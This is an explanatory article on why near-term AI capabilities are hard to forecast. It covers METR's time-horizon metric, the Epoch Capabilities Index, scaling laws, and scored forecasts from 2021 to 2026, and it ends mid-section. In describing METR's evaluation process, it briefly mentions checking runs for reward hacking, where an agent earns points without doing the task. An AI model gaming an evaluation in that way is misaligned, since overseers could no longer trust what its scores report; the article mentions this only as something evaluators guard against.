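# Why near-term AI capabilities are hard to forecast while the systems keep improving

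## What is being forecast

Near-term AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, from the next release to about eighteen months ahead. The most important systems here are large language models, which produce text, computer code and instructions to other software. Their abilities come from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers replace or revise these models every few weeks, but planners still want forecasts because a law, a security measure or a purchase takes months to prepare. Many leading developers have also committed to choosing safeguards based on their systems' measured capabilities (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

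Researchers disagree about why near-term AI capabilities are hard to forecast. Some blame the way forecasters read trends. Others blame the unevenness of individual skills, the speed of revision, the gap between a demonstration and daily use, or the nature of new knowledge. How well each explanation works depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted, and "what AI will be able to do" can mean several things.

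### The model and the system around it

In a first, very large training run on general data, a neural network learns to predict text. The result is the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful outputs so that the network produces more of them.

A forecaster who watches only one stage of training can miss what happens in the other. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, finds little difference in these figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models,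 which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

People usually use a model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools such as a browser or a terminal, keeps a memory of earlier steps, supplies standing instructions and retries after failures. A model and scaffold that together carry out many steps towards a goal are called an agent. The same model also often does better when it can use more computing power per answer to write out more reasoning, which developers offer as a choice of "effort".

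All these parts can change separately, so careful evaluators record which version they tested. A product name alone may refer to different snapshots (fixed versions of a model) at different times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives developers the dated name "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". The research institute Epoch AI lists test results under labels such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium", where "medium" is the effort setting.

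### Four things a forecast can be about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. In Epoch AI's results, the GPT-5 mini snapshot just mentioned scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection of problems, so a score is hard to interpret without the name of the test. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks reach saturation within one to three years.

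Someone might predict that by next summer AI will be able to do a programming job that takes a person four hours. This could be a prediction about a test score, meaning the result that a given snapshot will get on a given benchmark with a given scaffold and budget. Such a claim is easy to settle but narrow.

A forecast could also be about the best performance anyone can get out of the system. This is "capability" in the strict sense, meaning what a system can do when it is well prompted and equipped, regardless of what it usually does. Evaluators can't observe this directly, so they have to draw it out, which is called elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Staff try scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fix whatever causes spurious failures. They then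 run the model six times on every task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. They check whether it had a large enough budget and whether any run earned points without doing the task, which evaluators call reward hacking. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A model that still fails a task might have succeeded with a better scaffold, so the result is closer to a lower bound on capability than to a measurement of its ceiling.

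Third, a forecast can be about reliable everyday performance, which is what most employers have in mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are a company's estimates about its own staff and products, but they concern real work, unlike most benchmarks.

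Finally, the prediction may be about what the public can obtain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents two products that are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to customers in the company's trusted access programmes. Anthropic keeps other models internal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR staff who spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data saw test scores for three models better than any the public had seen. A prediction about the best existing model could therefore have come true while the same prediction about the best model on sale was still false.

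### Points, intervals and calibration

A forecast can be a single value ("the best model will score 70% on this benchmark next June") or an interval with a probability attached ("between 60% and 82%, with 80% confidence"). The single value is almost certainly wrong by some amount, and only the interval shows how wrong the forecaster expects to be.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster publishes ten intervals at 80% confidence, about eight should contain the result. If only four do, the intervals were probably too narrow, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in a hundred such sets. If all ten do, we can conclude little, because that happens to a well-calibrated forecaster about one time in nine. These odds assume that the ten results are independent. In AI they often aren't, because one surprisingly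 strong release can push up ten benchmark scores in the same week. A useful forecast must also be reasonably narrow, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score.

### METR's time horizon

Individual benchmarks saturate, so forecasters have looked for measures that stay useful for longer. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

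To construct it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person between one and thirty seconds; one of them, at three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had only their own estimates. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. The tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can verify success quickly, so every run counts as a success or a failure. To the results for each agent the researchers fit this curve:

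p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers fitted for each agent. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the agent's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by the same amount.

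For example, an invented agent might have h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86. With natural logarithms, the bracket for a one-hour task is log 2, or 0.69. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 0.60, and σ(0.60) is about 64%. The same steps give 23% for an eight-hour task. The curve crosses 80% at 24 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

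These numbers are easy to misread. The episode page for AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the method, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained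 it.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers a reason to measure difficulty by human time: agents fail less because they lack the skill for a single step than because they cannot string many steps together, and longer tasks have more steps. But difficulty does not rise as evenly with task length as the formula assumes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. A tenfold gain in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, which matters to anyone who extends the trend by counting multiples.

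The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, the time the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A forecast of the trend is therefore more reliable than a forecast of one model's horizon.

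The scale is least reliable at the top. When METR (2026) revised the test suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to only 31, and with so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. A correction that METR (2026) described in March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The full title of its 20 November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

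### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes another route and combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it uses the same S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that have scores on the benchmarks of both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. The scale's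 zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A capability score also leaves out emergent abilities, which are skills that larger models have, smaller models lack, and the smaller models' scores did not predict. Even so, the index tracks METR's scale fairly closely. Among models with both measurements, the capability score accounts for about 85% of the variation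 in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### How often the systems change

Anthropic's Claude models illustrate how often new systems are released. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. METR had measured its successor, Opus 4.6, by 20 February 2026, and an early version of a larger model, Mythos Preview, by 8 May. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes it as close to Opus 4.8 at lower prices. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. These are only some of the releases, and the Opus line alone went from 4.5 through 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 to 5.5 in less than a year.

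Competitors move at a similar speed. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, according to Epoch's count in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about eleven times in eighteen months. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six days later, and Google completed its Gemini 4 range the day after that, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). METR can take one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so an evaluation can be out of date before it is finished.

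## How recent forecasts turned out

Most people who published numerical forecasts of AI progress between 2021 and 2026 underestimated it. The errors were largest in mathematics and programming. Superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics) often made larger errors than AI experts did. But some forecasts overestimated progress, including promises by the heads of AI companies and parts of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress.

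### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). One benchmark was MATH, made up of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was about 13%. The best model scored 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they predicted 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about a third benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

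The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, held a larger tournament in 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, gave probabilities and tried to persuade each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). Superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups' forecasts were worse for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, which experts had given a probability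 of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not simply expect all technology to move slowly. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least thirty.

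In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a longer-range forecast in a report known as Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. She used comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and then estimated when developers would be able to afford it. Her dates centred on the 2050s. It is too early to score the forecast, but many people who accept its premises now expect an earlier date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the difference to faster progress in algorithms. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, but she assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more effective every year, and later data from Epoch AI put the gain at 200%. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies effectiveness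 by less than 4 and the higher rate by 243.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards human-level AI would be slower. Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers had already found the easy improvements for image recognition, but that many remained to be found for the most advanced systems.

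### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict scores on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the 421 respondents did rather well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exact on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, although the final score came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a competing model might have done better.

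Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, which uses problems from professional hacking competitions. Some had expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny. Forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 repairs to real software. Respondents were optimistic because developers tune their models for that benchmark and scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Those reasons still sound sensible, and Epoch AI couldn't say why scores stopped short of 90%.

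The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did worse on similar questions. It has regularly polled experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. Benjamin Todd, a panellist and co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel predicted lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he set many of his early forecasts between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster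 trend since.

If the two surveys counted scores in the same way, AI Digest's readers predicted a higher score on the same test than the panel did, for a date a year earlier and with about eight months' less information. So the difficulty of the question did not make the panel's mistake unavoidable.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, went out of date even faster. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. But the test then had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means five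 solved, and the 19-point error in the 2026 forecast amounts to about three problems. The four leading models had previously solved one each, three different problems in total.

### Time horizons

LEAP's panellists also predicted METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours and thinks he is on track.

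Cotra revised a similar forecast within two months. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because progress seemed to have sped up, Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By then she was working at METR, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

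This forecast has not yet proved to be an underestimate, though it is often listed as one. Growth at the old rate would turn 12 hours in February into a little over 30 by December, still within Cotra's original range. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably, so she found it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She may well be right, but METR's scale is unreliable for tasks that long, so we may never know whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast.

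### A Millennium Prize Problem

The largest miss in the record, if it stands, concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had settled only one. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which has run these surveys since 2016. The fourth, in December 2024, had 1,580 usable responses from people who had published at leading venues. Todd gives their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind as about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If the proof is correct, AI solved such a problem less than two years after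 the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

Respondents in the same series of surveys gave much earlier dates for programming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers collectively gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help by then.

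LEAP's panellists were less sceptical about mathematics than AI Impacts' respondents. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The jump after 2027 came mostly from a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether that was hype. OpenAI's claim came about 20 months after the remark, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though the claim came from a competitor.

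Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for a different reason. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Todd calls his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off". Yet LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no", and the people who gave the lowest probabilities will get the best scores. Some of them had read the prize rules, while others may just have doubted that AI could do the mathematics, and it won't be possible to tell the two groups apart by their scores.

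AI Impacts' respondents have also brought forward their dates for AI in general. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, compares the years by which they gave a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who make full use of their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would revise now. Three revisions in the same direction, by different samples of researchers, are weak evidence of a persistent bias towards late dates.

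### AI 2027 and the promises of company leaders

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research in the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of actual progress with their own numerical predictions, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65, so a year of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. They later added that data up to July 2026 pointed to about 0.75, and Todd cites a still later range of 0.7 to 0.9.

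In some areas, actual progress was far behind the scenario. The scenario put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The leading company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months in the scenario, while OpenAI's took about six. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with the scenario's $18 billion.

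The overall grade depends on how the authors count. It is 0.65 when they average categories and 0.75 when they average individual predictions. The time horizon is on schedule, at 1.04, if they compare it with the central path of their forecasting model, but scores 0.66 if they compare it with the graph they had published, which contained an error. Todd adds that the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Their own forecast therefore made events more likely to fall behind the scenario than to overtake it.

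People who expect fast progress have forecast reasonably well overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's employees finished 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 entrants in the AI Digest survey. Their predictions were too high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, the benchmarks where they did worst relative to other entrants.

Company leaders made bolder predictions and attached dates to them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that was true of some teams inside AI companies at most. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that agents sold as personal assistants, to book travel for example, struggled to find users.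 But Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $500 million a year by September 2025.

People were optimistic partly because they expected training on checkable tasks to improve models at messier work too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, training models to follow instructions had generalized to almost everything users asked for, so people in the industry expected the same of training in reasoning. During 2025 the new models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but their other abilities did not improve as hoped. Todd concludes that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that when they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen. An error of up to a year matters much more when planning next year's budget than when forecasting the decade.

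### Revenue, everyday use and public concern

Forecasts of AI use mostly weren't too high, though they should have been if AI companies oversell their products. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting value that was some months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting value would have yielded only $19.2 billion. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

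Revenue doesn't measure how much of people's work AI does. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasters overestimated the public's reaction to AI. AI Digest's median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would call computers or technological change the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to push the number above 5%.

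The main cases, in order of date, are these:

| Forecasters and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 67.5% | Too low |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025: 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | AI reached it in July 2025 | Too low |
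| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026; not validated | Too late, if the proof holds |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
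| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | $16 billion combined revenue by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
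| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 12 hours in February | Not settled |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

### Is the record a fair sample?

Some of the imbalance comes from scoring forecasts early. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 can be proved too low in September, when a model passes it, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd scored forecasts in October and Cotra in March, so among those due in December they could find only underestimates. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it doesn't count as a miss yet. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because every question closed at the end of 2025. Its benchmark errors were smaller and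 included both overestimates and underestimates.

But AI Digest's respondents were unusual. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got a 10% response rate. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey found its names. That would make the answers too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns, however, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Choosing respondents with proven forecasting records doesn't remove the problem. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that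 his own group of successful forecasters expected much more from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

Superforecasters' past successes may also have taught them to be too cautious. In that tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who answers hundreds of questions like these learns that cautious forecasts usually score well. Sempere points out that predicting no change works well only until a change occurs.

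The wording of a question can matter as much as who is asked. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer. LEAP had a similar problem when it asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario for 2030. A 2025 forum post, whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, objected that the answers don't show how likely the panellists think each scenario is. Someone who is 70% sure of slow progress could reasonably predict that nearly everyone will choose the slow scenario. The institute revised its report, as recorded in a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

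Organisers also prefer questions they can settle cleanly, such as those about benchmark scores. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. For dangerous capabilities, the survey relied on OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and OpenAI did. OpenAI abolished its persuasion category during the year, so nobody could score that forecast. Far fewer resolved questions are about whether AI can run a project, deal with customers or do most of somebody's job. So although the record is a good guide to how well people forecast test scores, it is a poor guide to how well they forecast AI's ability to do ordinary work.

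The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen looks right so far. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute found AI level with superforecasters in July 2026, and that an AI system won a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in September. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the institute's benchmark can show. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written when superforecasters still led overall, the company objects that most of the resolved questions were short-range ones with plenty of data, where AI has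 an advantage.

Finally, the misses are related. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong four times. Treating the outcomes as unrelated would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, which would exaggerate how badly the forecasters did. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Navier–Stokes claim are also closely related, since they all involve mathematics or programming and followed the arrival of reasoning models. The dozen or so underestimates since 2021 probably amount to two or three separate surprises. The revenue forecasts are the best evidence that the underestimation went beyond tests, because customers had to decide that the systems were worth paying for.

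## The view that overall progress is regular enough to extrapolate

If most forecasters underestimated AI, one explanation is that they misread a fairly regular trend. On this view, nobody can predict an individual release, but the best systems improve overall at a steady enough rate that forecasters would have done well by measuring it properly and extrapolating. Supporters can point out that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as a company trains it with more computation, and that a score combining many benchmarks has risen almost in a straight line across companies since late 2024.

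### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 forecast

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The best-established scaling laws concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this formula:

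L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the loss that remains however large C becomes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to real models. Since b is negative, the first term, which is the avoidable loss, shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in computation would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the avoidable loss forms a straight line, which is easy to extend.

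Training GPT-4 took too much computation for OpenAI to experiment at full size. It trained smaller models by the same method, with up to 10,000 times less computation, and fitted a formula relating their loss to the computation used. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate, although it used no partial results from the run.

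Users care about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The average of −log(pass rate) roughly followed another power law, αC^(−k), where C is the computation used in training. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty for smaller models, and extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

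*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) explains why a law for loss might yield a law for pass rates. A model must produce every token of an answer, so its chance of success is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which equals e^(−total loss on the answer). For a 100-token answer with a loss of 0.04 per token, the chance of success is e^(−4), or about 2%. Halving the loss three times raises that chance to 14%, then 37%, then 61%. The pass rate seems to rise suddenly, although the loss falls by the same proportion each time. The derivation suits short programs better than long projects, because it assumes that one wording of the correct answer is much more likely than any other and that the loss on every token falls towards zero at the same rate.

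GPT-4 shows that a developer can forecast a much larger model's performance from small ones, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI used the same training method throughout and made predictions only for problems that the small models sometimes solved. Outsiders could not have made the same forecast because the company kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret. OpenAI's perplexity figures also suggest that most of its progress since GPT-4 came from training done after the base model. If so, a law for base-model loss would have missed that progress. The case for extrapolation therefore now relies on measurements of finished systems.

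### A straight line through many benchmarks

The capability scores calculated by Ho and colleagues rise roughly in a straight line over time. The method doesn't force this pattern, because it uses neither release dates nor training computation to calculate the scores. Among models that were the best available when they came out, capability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

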